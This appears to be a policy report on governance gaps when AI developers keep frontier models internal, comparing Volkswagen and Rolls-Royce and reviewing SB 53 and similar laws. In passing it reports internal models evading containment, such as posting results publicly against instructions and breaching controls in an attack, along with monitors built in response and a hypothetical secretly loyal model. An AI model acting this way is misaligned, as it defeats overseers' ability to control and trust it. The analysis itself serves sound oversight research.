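In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model reportedly able to find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release the model widely, because attackers could have used it. Instead, the company gave access to a handful of companies that run critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*.

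The public therefore knew that the model existed and why they could not use it. But the decision was Anthropic's alone, and Just Security points out that no government could have stopped the company from deciding otherwise. Within weeks, there were also reports that people not on Anthropic's list of approved users had gained access to the model.

Anthropic's own researchers used Mythos Preview too. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted on 1 August that they had spent $100,000 on tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) to look for weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic chose to publicise this project, but an executive who had asked the same model for help against a regulator would not have publicised that request.

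### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that staff had been using the model inside the company in a limited and monitored way. According to the paper, the model could work alone for very long periods and sometimes got around the restrictions meant to contain it.

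OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and built a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions. When it replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access several weeks before the July post, so nobody outside the company could have objected to the decision in time.

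OpenAI explained that it deploys models gradually because tests cannot predict every failure, and this episode supports this. It did not say how many employees had access, and the post does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The deployment would count as secret only if somebody entitled to know about it had not been told. The public had known about the model since May, but not about its behaviour.

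One sign did reach outsiders by accident. In an internal test, OpenAI gave the model a public benchmark task, training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to report its results only inside the company. The model got past its restrictions and posted the results on GitHub, where people compete on the benchmark. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several contestants had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries. They could judge the method without knowing what the model had done to publish it.

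Outsiders know even less about the unreleased model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had deactivated it by September without publicly naming it, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). A company can therefore develop and retire a model without outsiders learning its name.

### The model behind 722 mathematics papers

OpenAI has repeatedly used unreleased models for mathematics. In February it ran one on the ten research-level problems described in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). On 8 September it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Its paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), credits the solution to an internal system.

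On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the model's name, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Without the name, outsiders cannot tell whether a model released later wrote the papers unless OpenAI says so.

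Mathematicians could read the results but not use the model. A week earlier, AGMAI, an advisory group whose advice OpenAI says it drew on, had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use (*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, 2026). Constantin reports that the group also warned of a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly.

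Publication let outsiders check the model's mathematical proofs. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after somebody found a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42 per cent of the main results had proofs that a computer could check. But readers could not tell from any of this what else OpenAI's staff had asked the model to do.

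OpenAI has been more secretive about a later result. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Checking first is sensible, given the sign error, but it also gives the five physicists a head start on whatever the proof makes possible.

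A critic's blog post, *Getting Access*, repeats a rumour that a small group of American physicists is arranging preferred access to models from three AI companies. It also claims that academics at a recent workshop were afraid to discuss ideas in front of people with links to those companies, who might use better models to exploit the ideas. This is hearsay, but the fear is reasonable, because a private model can be an advantage over competitors even in a subject where nobody is likely to get hurt.

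### GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The company was pausing internal work with Astra wherever its controls were not yet strict enough, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

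OpenAI planned to sell a version that refuses much of this work and to give the full capabilities to a small group of testers first. Forlini reports that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, but that OpenAI would not name the organisations. OpenAI said it wanted to help defenders without helping attackers. Forlini adds that OpenAI also sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

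OpenAI later limited an even stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, in a similar way. On 5 November it offered the model to some customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for people who test systems by attacking them. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI says the model is better than Astra at most hacking tasks, even when Astra does not refuse.

### Telling caution from hoarding

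Anthropic and OpenAI may have been sincere about their reasons for keeping models internal, but a company hoarding a model for its own advantage would give the same reasons, and they might be true in its case too. The two cases differ in who uses the model, what they use it for, and who can check this.

Outsiders can see some evidence of why a company keeps a model internal. A company worried about a model's dangers should restrict its own staff as well as its customers. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, and wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that only wanted to stay ahead would have less reason to accept such delays. But this is OpenAI's own account, and restrictions on staff could still exempt the chief executive.

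It also helps if the company withholds only the dangerous abilities. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is the same underlying model as its public Claude Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards on hacking and biology. Anthropic charges the same price for both and requires organisations to pass a verification programme to use Mythos, TecAdmin reports. The public therefore gets most of the model's abilities. By contrast, OpenAI released only the results from its mathematics model.

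Independent users can provide another check. In *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, OpenAI names NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and several national agencies among those with access to its cyber models. The EU agency has published its own findings, and software maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed from a review that used these and other models. Such users can report what a model does for them, but not how OpenAI's executives use it. A government that depends on early access may also be reluctant to complain.

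Withholding models has drawbacks too, so outsiders should not treat wide release as proof of good faith. Forlini reports that Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model during the July attack because Anthropic's models refused to help. Some security researchers say that OpenAI's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. Even if they are right, OpenAI may still be right to keep the strongest hacking tools from strangers.

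A good log of internal use would be better evidence than any of these signs, if the executives could not edit it and the people reading it did not work for them. A veto over transactions would not produce such a log, and none of the OpenAI Foundation's six consent rights covers keeping a model inside the company or giving a few testers access to it.

### What a six-month lead might be worth

Suppose a private team has a model six months ahead of the best one for sale. One way to express the lead is by task length, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. If task length doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months multiplies it by 2^(*L*/*d*).

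The table assumes a doubling time of four months, roughly the recent pace, with three and seven months as the fast and slow cases. It also assumes open models, whose weights anyone can download, are three to twelve months behind the best model on sale. The private team would then be nine to eighteen months ahead of open models. The last row uses a capability index, which combines scores on many tests into one number, and assumes the best score rises 15 points a year.

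| Assumed growth | Lead over the best model on sale (6 months) | Lead over open models, short lag (9 months) | Lead over open models, long lag (18 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length doubles every 3 months | 4 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| Task length doubles every 4 months | 2.8 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |
| Task length doubles every 7 months | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| Index rises 15 points a year | 7.5 points | 11 points | 22.5 points |

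If the best model on sale can do two days' work, the private one can do between about three and a half and eight days' work, or nearly six in the middle case. With that extra capacity, it might carry out most of a research project on how to influence a regulator rather than just draft a memo about it. The team could also run many copies at once, which the table does not account for.

People who rely on open models are much worse off. If everyone keeps the same pace, they must wait nine to eighteen months for a model as good as the one the private team has today, and by then the team will have a better one. The private team's six-month lead adds to the assumed lag of open models and is about as long as that lag.

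These multiples overstate what the team gains. A model that handles tasks four times as long doesn't give its owner four times the influence over a legislature, because much of that influence depends on trust, timing and luck. Competitors may also have unreleased models. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have reported advances in AI mathematics too, so OpenAI's lead over them is probably smaller than its lead over the public.

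The 2026 cases also do not prove that any model stayed internal for as long as six months. OpenAI published results from an internal version of Astra about a month before it released the model. Its long-running model was at least two months old in July, when OpenAI described its internal use. Both periods are minimums, since each model existed before OpenAI mentioned it.

### Whether a lead could feed itself

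A lead would grow if the private model helped the company do research faster than its competitors. If the company works *s* times as fast as they do, a lead of six months becomes 6 + (*s* − 1) × *t* months after *t* months. After a year, the lead is a little over seven months if *s* = 1.1 and about thirteen months if *s* = 1.6.

AI already does much of the work at these companies, by their own figures. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI writes about 90 per cent of the company's code. At OpenAI, agents put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June 2026 they still did less work than the humans. By mid-August the median researcher using coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on them at public prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the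 road to self-improving AI*.

These figures measure effort and spending, not discoveries. Suppose half the time on a project goes into work that agents do four times as fast, and the other half into waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. The whole project then goes only 1.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents could at most double its speed. If competitors use similar agents, the company's advantage over them is smaller still.

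For acceleration to sustain itself, each new model would have to speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner, even though the remaining problems may be harder and the experiments more expensive. The figures on agents' work do not show this, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. The growth in agent work also depends on chips and electricity, which people have to buy.

In August, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The research did not carry on without people. But an executive could benefit from a private model even if the acceleration it provided were not self-sustaining. A steady advantage of 1.6 times, if competitors lacked it, would more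 than double his lead in a year.

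## Volkswagen and Rolls-Royce: state blocking rights beside hidden misconduct

There is no direct evidence of how long an AI developer's leaders could hide misuse of an internal model from a state with a veto. The closest evidence comes from two older manufacturers, Volkswagen and Rolls-Royce. Governments held special blocking rights in both companies while people inside them committed and concealed crimes, for about nine years at Volkswagen and more than twenty at Rolls-Royce.

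### Lower Saxony's place at Volkswagen

A 1960 law on Volkswagen's privatisation gave special rights to Lower Saxony, the German state where the carmaker has its headquarters. The European Court of Justice's *The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital* (2007) explains that the law raised the majority needed for certain shareholder resolutions from the 75 per cent required by German company law to 80 per cent, so Lower Saxony could block them with its 20 per cent holding. The law also capped every shareholder's votes at 20 per cent and let Lower Saxony and the federal government each appoint two members of the supervisory board, which oversees the company's managers.

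The court ruled in 2007 that these rights deterred investors from other EU countries and that Germany had not justified them. Germany's 2008 revision of the law dropped the voting cap and the right to appoint board members but kept the 20 per cent blocking minority, as ECGI notes. The court allowed the 20 per cent threshold in 2013, although the threshold at other German public companies is 25 per cent, according to *EU Top Court Holds Up State's Say In Volkswagen*. Volkswagen's articles of association still contained provisions equivalent to the old law, and EUbusiness reported in 2008 that there were no plans to change them. Lower Saxony therefore kept its two board seats, which the usual British golden share did not offer.

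The state's governor, Stephan Weil, called the 2013 ruling a good day for the state and for Volkswagen's employees. At that time, some Volkswagen employees had been cheating American regulators for seven years.

### What the software did

The United States requires carmakers to get a certificate for each new model before selling it. Its limit on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that diesel engines produce in quantity, became much stricter for model year 2007. Volkswagen managers realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the new limit and still attracted enough American customers. The US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* describes the scheme they adopted in response, which Volkswagen admitted in the agreement.

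Regulators test cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected this pattern. The car controlled its emissions well enough to pass the test, but on the road it switched to a mode with much weaker controls. Cars with a larger engine, developed by Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, used less exhaust-cleaning fluid in ordinary driving than in tests, which let Audi fit a smaller tank and leave more room for luggage. The companies put such software into about 585,000 cars sold in the United States from 2009 to 2015.

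Many people at Volkswagen knew about the software. Junior engineers objected to it in the autumn of 2006, and a supervisor told them in November to carry on and not to get caught. In 2012 some cars developed faults, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road. Two supervisors who heard this explanation told the engineers to destroy the document that illustrated it. The engineers then improved the software by having it check whether the steering wheel was turning, since the wheel does not turn when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen added this feature to customers' cars during maintenance and told the customers that the update would benefit their cars.

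The supervisors in the plea agreement are senior employees below Volkswagen's management board. The agreement does not cover what anyone on the supervisory board knew, so it does not prove that Lower Saxony's representatives were unaware of the scheme. But its account of how the scheme came to light gives them no role.

### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to know how European diesel cars performed on American roads, so it hired a team at West Virginia University. According to slides by the team's research centre, CAFEE (2019), the team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and got about $69,000, and "serendipity played a major role".

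Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes in California. They did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies two of them as Volkswagens. The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), also tested the two Volkswagens in its laboratory.

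| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory (limit about 0.043 g/km) | On the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car | not tested | within the limit, except about 10 times over it in the hills |

These results were suspicious but did not prove fraud. The third car's emissions had also gone far over the limit on one kind of road. Thompson and colleagues suggested a technical cause for some of the first Volkswagen's excess emissions and warned against applying their findings to cars other than these three.

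CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed up on the results by repeating tests and asking increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen's supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and in October 2014 employees blamed the results on driving patterns and technical problems. The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which Volkswagen could not sell uncertified. On 18 August 2015 supervisors approved a script for the next day's meeting with CARB that would have kept the software hidden. An employee disobeyed it and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on the rollers.

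Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating two weeks later. Around that time, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

### Rolls-Royce's special share and its bribes

Rolls-Royce makes aircraft engines and the nuclear propulsion plants of all the Royal Navy's submarines. The British government already held its special share in the company in 1987. Rolls-Royce's *Annual Report 2025* gives the current terms, some of which may have differed in earlier decades. No foreign shareholder may hold more than 15 per cent of the votes. The company needs the government's consent to dispose of all or a material part of its nuclear propulsion business or of the group's assets. The government can also veto changes to certain articles of association, including those on directors' nationality, but it has no vote at general meetings.

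The government held this share while Rolls-Royce was paying bribes abroad. The offences, committed between 1989 and 2013, included bribing foreign officials and falsifying the accounts of payments to intermediaries, according to Macfarlanes' *Rolls-Royce and the Serious Fraud Office agree a £500m deferred prosecution agreement* (2017). A case summary by i-law lists corruption in Indonesia, Thailand, India, Russia, Nigeria, China and Malaysia.

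Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors suspend charges as long as the company meets agreed conditions. The judge in *SFO v Rolls-Royce plc & anor* (Leveson, 2017) called Rolls-Royce's agreement "by far, the largest" of the three that British prosecutors had so far brought to court. Rolls-Royce paid £497 million, of which £258 million was profit from the crimes and the rest was a penalty, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Rolls-Royce PLC*. Settlements in the United States and Brazil brought the total to about £671 million (JD Supra's *Rolls-Royce Global Enforcement Action*).

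The investigation began in 2012, when the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, came across internet posts with allegations about Rolls-Royce's business in China and Indonesia and asked the company for information. Rolls-Royce then investigated itself and handed over 30 million documents. According to Burges Salmon's *SFO fines Rolls-Royce £497m for bribery offences*, the documents included an internal report from 2010 that had already identified wrongdoing. The company had not passed the report to the SFO at the time.

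### Consent, knowledge and delay

Neither scheme needed the state's consent. Volkswagen's managers could write engine software without a shareholders' vote, and Rolls-Royce's bribes were too small to count as a disposal of a material part of its assets.

The American certificate is a more interesting comparison because it gave regulators a veto over the product itself. Volkswagen had to apply every model year, describe each device that altered the emission controls, and justify it. It left the cheating software out of its applications, and the regulators approved the cars year after year. Their veto covered the right decision but was useless while they relied on Volkswagen for information.

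Regulators did not always uncover the misconduct even when they suspected it. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve Audi's larger diesel cars until the company confirmed they did not have the same problem. CARB could have kept refusing until Audi proved the cars were clean, but it accepted the company's assurance instead. Audi's employees gave CARB a false presentation on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. The EPA discovered the software in them that November.

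Lower Saxony's representatives could have asked Volkswagen's managers about emissions, though they had no obvious reason to before the road tests. A scandal could also hurt the state, which owned a fifth of the company and cared about its jobs. The British government's special share in Rolls-Royce did not include a board seat, at least on its present terms. A right to see internal investigations might have given the government the 2010 report, but only if somebody had thought to ask for it. A duty on Rolls-Royce to hand over every report of suspected bribery would not have depended on anyone asking.

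Even if either government had learned of the misconduct early, its special rights would have been poorly suited to stopping it. Lower Saxony could have blocked shareholder resolutions, but it could not have ordered engineers to remove the software, and its two representatives would have had to persuade the rest of the supervisory board to act. The British government could act against the bribes through the SFO, which can prosecute companies in which the state holds no share.

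The employee's disclosure came 17 months after Volkswagen first saw the road results, even though regulators were asking questions for most of that time. The SFO made its first inquiry to Rolls-Royce 23 years after the earliest offences. An AI developer's chief executive who wanted to influence an election or defeat an inquiry might need only a few months.

### A monitor with access

Volkswagen pleaded guilty, paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine, and accepted an independent monitor for three years. The government chose Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. The plea agreement required the monitorship but expressly excluded it from the conditions of Volkswagen's probation. Thompson was also to serve as the auditor under a court decree in the civil case.

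The monitor had access that an ownership veto does not provide. Volkswagen had to give him the documents, facilities and employees he reasonably asked for within his mandate. It had to adopt the recommendations in his first report within 150 days, or object within 60 days and propose an alternative. If he believed a crime had taken place, he had to tell prosecutors immediately, and he was supposed to bypass the company if senior managers might be involved. He also had to report any unjustified refusal to give him information.

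His powers were limited. Volkswagen could withhold legally privileged papers from him, and his reports were confidential. He could rely on the company's own audits if he trusted them. Under the agreement, he was not expected to examine every part of the business, and Porsche was excluded even though some of its cars had contained the software.

The plea agreement also gave prosecutors a form of veto over transactions. Volkswagen had to give them 30 days' notice before selling or merging a material business. Prosecutors could require the buyer to take on the same obligations, and could stop any deal that would frustrate the agreement. This is a sensible use of a veto because it kept the company from escaping inspection by changing its legal form. An AI developer's inspectors could benefit from similar protection.

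It is difficult to get a company to accept a monitor before harm occurs. Volkswagen agreed to one when the recommended fine under the sentencing guidelines was at least $17 billion. A developer whose leaders have not been caught has no comparable reason to accept one.

### What an internal model gives off

Volkswagen and Rolls-Royce broke the law to sell more cars and engines, not to gain political power. A fraud on that scale needs many participants, and at Volkswagen one of them eventually talked. An executive's project with a private model would be easier to hide in that respect, because he might need only a dozen loyal people, or fewer as AI takes over their work.

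The special rights in both companies were designed to protect ownership, not to detect fraud, so they did not malfunction. Two well-known scandals also cannot show how often states with such rights miss misconduct, because few people would have heard of a fraud that a state's board member quietly stopped in its first month.

The West Virginia team could test Volkswagen's cars because Volkswagen sold them to the public, and could compare the exhaust with a legal limit. But outsiders can't buy an AI model that a developer keeps to itself, and there is no published limit on how much a chief executive may use it for his own ends.

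A model used only inside a company still leaves some traces outside it. OpenAI's agents left evidence on Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model produced papers that anyone could check. A data centre's electricity use can be measured, but it doesn't show whether a model is designing a drug or planning a campaign against a regulator. If the model advises an executive on how to win over two directors, they may notice only that he has become more persuasive.

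Outside tests of the model in a controlled setting would help, but Volkswagen's cars passed that kind of test for years, and the fraud showed up only when somebody measured them in ordinary use. An internal model is ordinarily used on the developer's own computers, so the nearest equivalent of the portable equipment would be a recorder whose logs the executives could not alter. The West Virginia team did not need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars, but a developer can refuse to let anyone install such a recorder unless a law or contract obliges it to.

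## Laws that make developers report internal use

SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, does not require that kind of recorder, but since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to report to the state on the risks of models they use internally, even when nobody is planning a transaction. How much these reports reveal about a company's leaders depends on who writes them and what counts as a risk.

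### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main rules on internal use apply only to large developers, meaning those whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is an odd test for this purpose, because a company funded by investors and selling nothing would not have to send the state summaries about its internal models, however capable they were. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would not face the fines, which apply only to large developers.

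A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages risks from internal use and how it stops insiders from altering or copying unreleased models without authorization. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

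The office may show these summaries only to staff with a specific need to see them, and Californians cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. The office and the Attorney General may send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. The public gets a transparency report only when the company makes a new model available to outsiders.

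Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents require that people have already been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Even the Hugging Face attack might not qualify. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but a lawyer could dispute that they deceived OpenAI, or could argue that a hacking test was designed to bring out such behaviour.

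Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is small next to the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026. The law does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to stop using a model.

### Misuse that is not a "catastrophic risk"

The summaries cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

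- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The table applies this definition to several things a chief executive might do with an unreleased model.

| Use of the model | Catastrophic risk? | Reason |
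|---|---|---|
| He has it work out how to persuade legislators to weaken a regulator | No | Nobody is hurt, no property is damaged, and persuasion is not on the list |
| He trades on its forecasts, and other investors' shares lose $2 billion in value | No | Loss of the value of equity does not count |
| He directs it step by step to hack a rival, causing $2 billion of damage | Probably not | A person oversees the attack |
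| He tells it to ruin the rival and leaves the method to the model, with the same damage | Probably | The model attacks without meaningful oversight |
| He trains it to be secretly loyal to him | Sometimes | It might evade the company's control, but the casualties or damage must also be large enough |
| He plans a coup with its advice, and soldiers kill 100 people | Probably not | Advice on strategy is not on the list |
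| He sends out armed drones that the model controls alone, and they kill 100 people | Yes | The model kills without meaningful oversight |

On the ordinary meaning of the words, an executive who supervises his project closely is less likely to have to report it than one who lets the model run by itself. A judge might read the text differently and decide that oversight by a criminal is not "meaningful".

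The legislators were mainly worried about other dangers, and their findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments added the exemption for loss of equity value and another for lawful federal activity. The equity exemption makes some sense, because otherwise a good new product that ruined a competitor's share price might count as a catastrophe. The federal exemption is more troubling here, because if an executive shared his private model with a president, whatever the government lawfully did with it would fall outside the definition.

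The chief executive whose team of twelve used a private model against a regulator and his own directors would therefore have no catastrophic risk to report from that project. The model might still appear in a summary, because it is good at hacking and the company might have to assess the risk that it escapes. The state would then learn that the model exists, but not what the twelve employees ask it.

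SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover how the company reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively." The executive could argue that use by twelve people is not extensive.

### Does the law reach a model that is never released?

California's SB 53 makes developers report internal use through summaries and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses nearly the same wording on internal use, according to Kwon and Casper's January 2026 comparison. In the version they read, developers had 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and large developers had to register with the state before developing or operating a frontier model there. Officials learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which models those companies have.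 That version also lacked California's protection for whistleblowers. New York has since finalised the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, so some details may differ.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. These could meaningfully reduce internal misuse if auditors are allowed to examine unreleased models and see who uses them. An audit that only checks whether a company follows its published framework would miss whatever the framework leaves out.

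The European Union's AI Act is less direct, but Kwon and Casper think it would usually cover internal models. The act regulates general-purpose models that a company places on the market. A recital, part of the act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into an AI system that is in service, which includes a system the company supplies for its own use. Connecting a model to tools and company data would normally count as building it into a system. The exemption for systems built solely for scientific research should not apply to a company that uses its model to develop products.

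This reading is untested, and it seems to require use within the EU, so it might not cover a private team in San Francisco. Kwon and Casper also find that for purely internal models, European regulators would mostly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. Detailed reports on a model's capabilities are due when the company places the model on the market.

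The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two American senators introduced in September 2025, would give officials access to a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would have to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would also apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring of models in training and evaluation, in case they break through another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. Such a rule might have helped in July, when OpenAI was not running its monitors on the agents, but it would do less to stop an executive from misusing a model that follows his instructions.

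### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two safety frameworks. It adopted the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) voluntarily. It published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European code of practice, a set of detailed rules that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. But SB 53 fines a company for breaking the framework it publishes under that law, and OpenAI has designated the newer one as that framework. Not For Private Gain argues that this casts doubt on the promises that appear only in the older framework, such as the promise to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities.

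As its critics say, the newer framework largely leaves out internal models. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", and the internal cases are those where a model might get around oversight. A model that obediently helps an executive mislead a regulator would be unlikely to qualify.

The newer framework's list of risks includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference and influence operations. SB 53 has no similar category, so this one presumably comes from the European code. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, sets no risk levels for it, and suggests that monitoring after deployment may be the best remedy. That monitoring may never start for a model that never reaches customers.

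The security chapter does cover unreleased models, and it lists encryption of the weights, approval by more than one person, detailed logs, and checks for unusual activity by employees. The logs might well record a private team's activity, but OpenAI does not promise to show them to anyone outside the company.

The *Preparedness Framework* covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they represent a substantial advance in capability. Its coverage is wider than the newer text's, but much of the protection is against the model rather than the people using it. OpenAI ties its safeguards against misuse to external deployment. For large-scale internal use of a model with "High" hacking ability, it requires safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model pursues aims of its own. The main text mentions malicious insiders only in connection with the Critical level and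 leaves the safeguards for that level to a later version.

Astra has since reached that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version, which it does not seem to have published yet.

Political uses are missing from the older framework because OpenAI removed persuasion from it in April 2025. OpenAI reasoned that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec and policies against using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. Those policies could restrain customers, but a chief executive could exempt his own team unless someone with power over him enforced them.

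### When the suspect writes the report

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, the company's top leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. Executives who control this process can also influence what the company tells the state. SB 53 does not specify who inside a company must prepare the summaries or require anyone outside it to check them, and the state does not receive the test results behind them. The California State Assembly considered an earlier draft that required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

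Volkswagen's applications to the American regulators were self-reports too, and they left out the cheating software.

Self-reporting is still worth having. To write an honest summary, staff must ask which models are in use, so an executive with a secret project has to tell them or deceive them. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework is also a violation in itself, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. An Attorney General might find such a lie easier to prove than an abuse of power. But a summary that omits a lobbying campaign is not false, because SB 53 does not require summaries to cover lobbying.

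A six-week campaign could also begin and end between two quarterly summaries. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and changes it every day in February. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company itself decides whether any of the changes was large enough to disclose.

Kwon and Casper discuss several remedies, including logs that outsiders can audit, periodic inspections, and duties that depend on what a model does inside the company, whatever the company calls it. They compare this with American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. They also mention personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. Such liability looks particularly useful against misuse by leaders, since a fine paid by the company would barely affect the person responsible. Another of their options is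 to restrict external releases until a company shows that its internal use complies. This would hurt most developers, but not one that wanted to keep its best model to itself.

None of these remedies would help much if the law still didn't cover political misuse. A rule aimed at leaders could require the company to report who has sole use of each unreleased model, and whether they have used it on matters involving a regulator, an election or the company's own directors. Companies would object, with some reason, that this would expose confidential information. But Kwon and Casper note that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals already have ways to check confidential information without publishing it.

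### Whistleblowers, and how many of them there are

An employee can report information that an executive omits. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law's rules for developers. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

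Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response to the report. At least once a quarter, they must share these reports with their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. An engineer's complaint about the chief executive should therefore reach the board without going through him. OpenAI's directors had no such guarantee in 2023.

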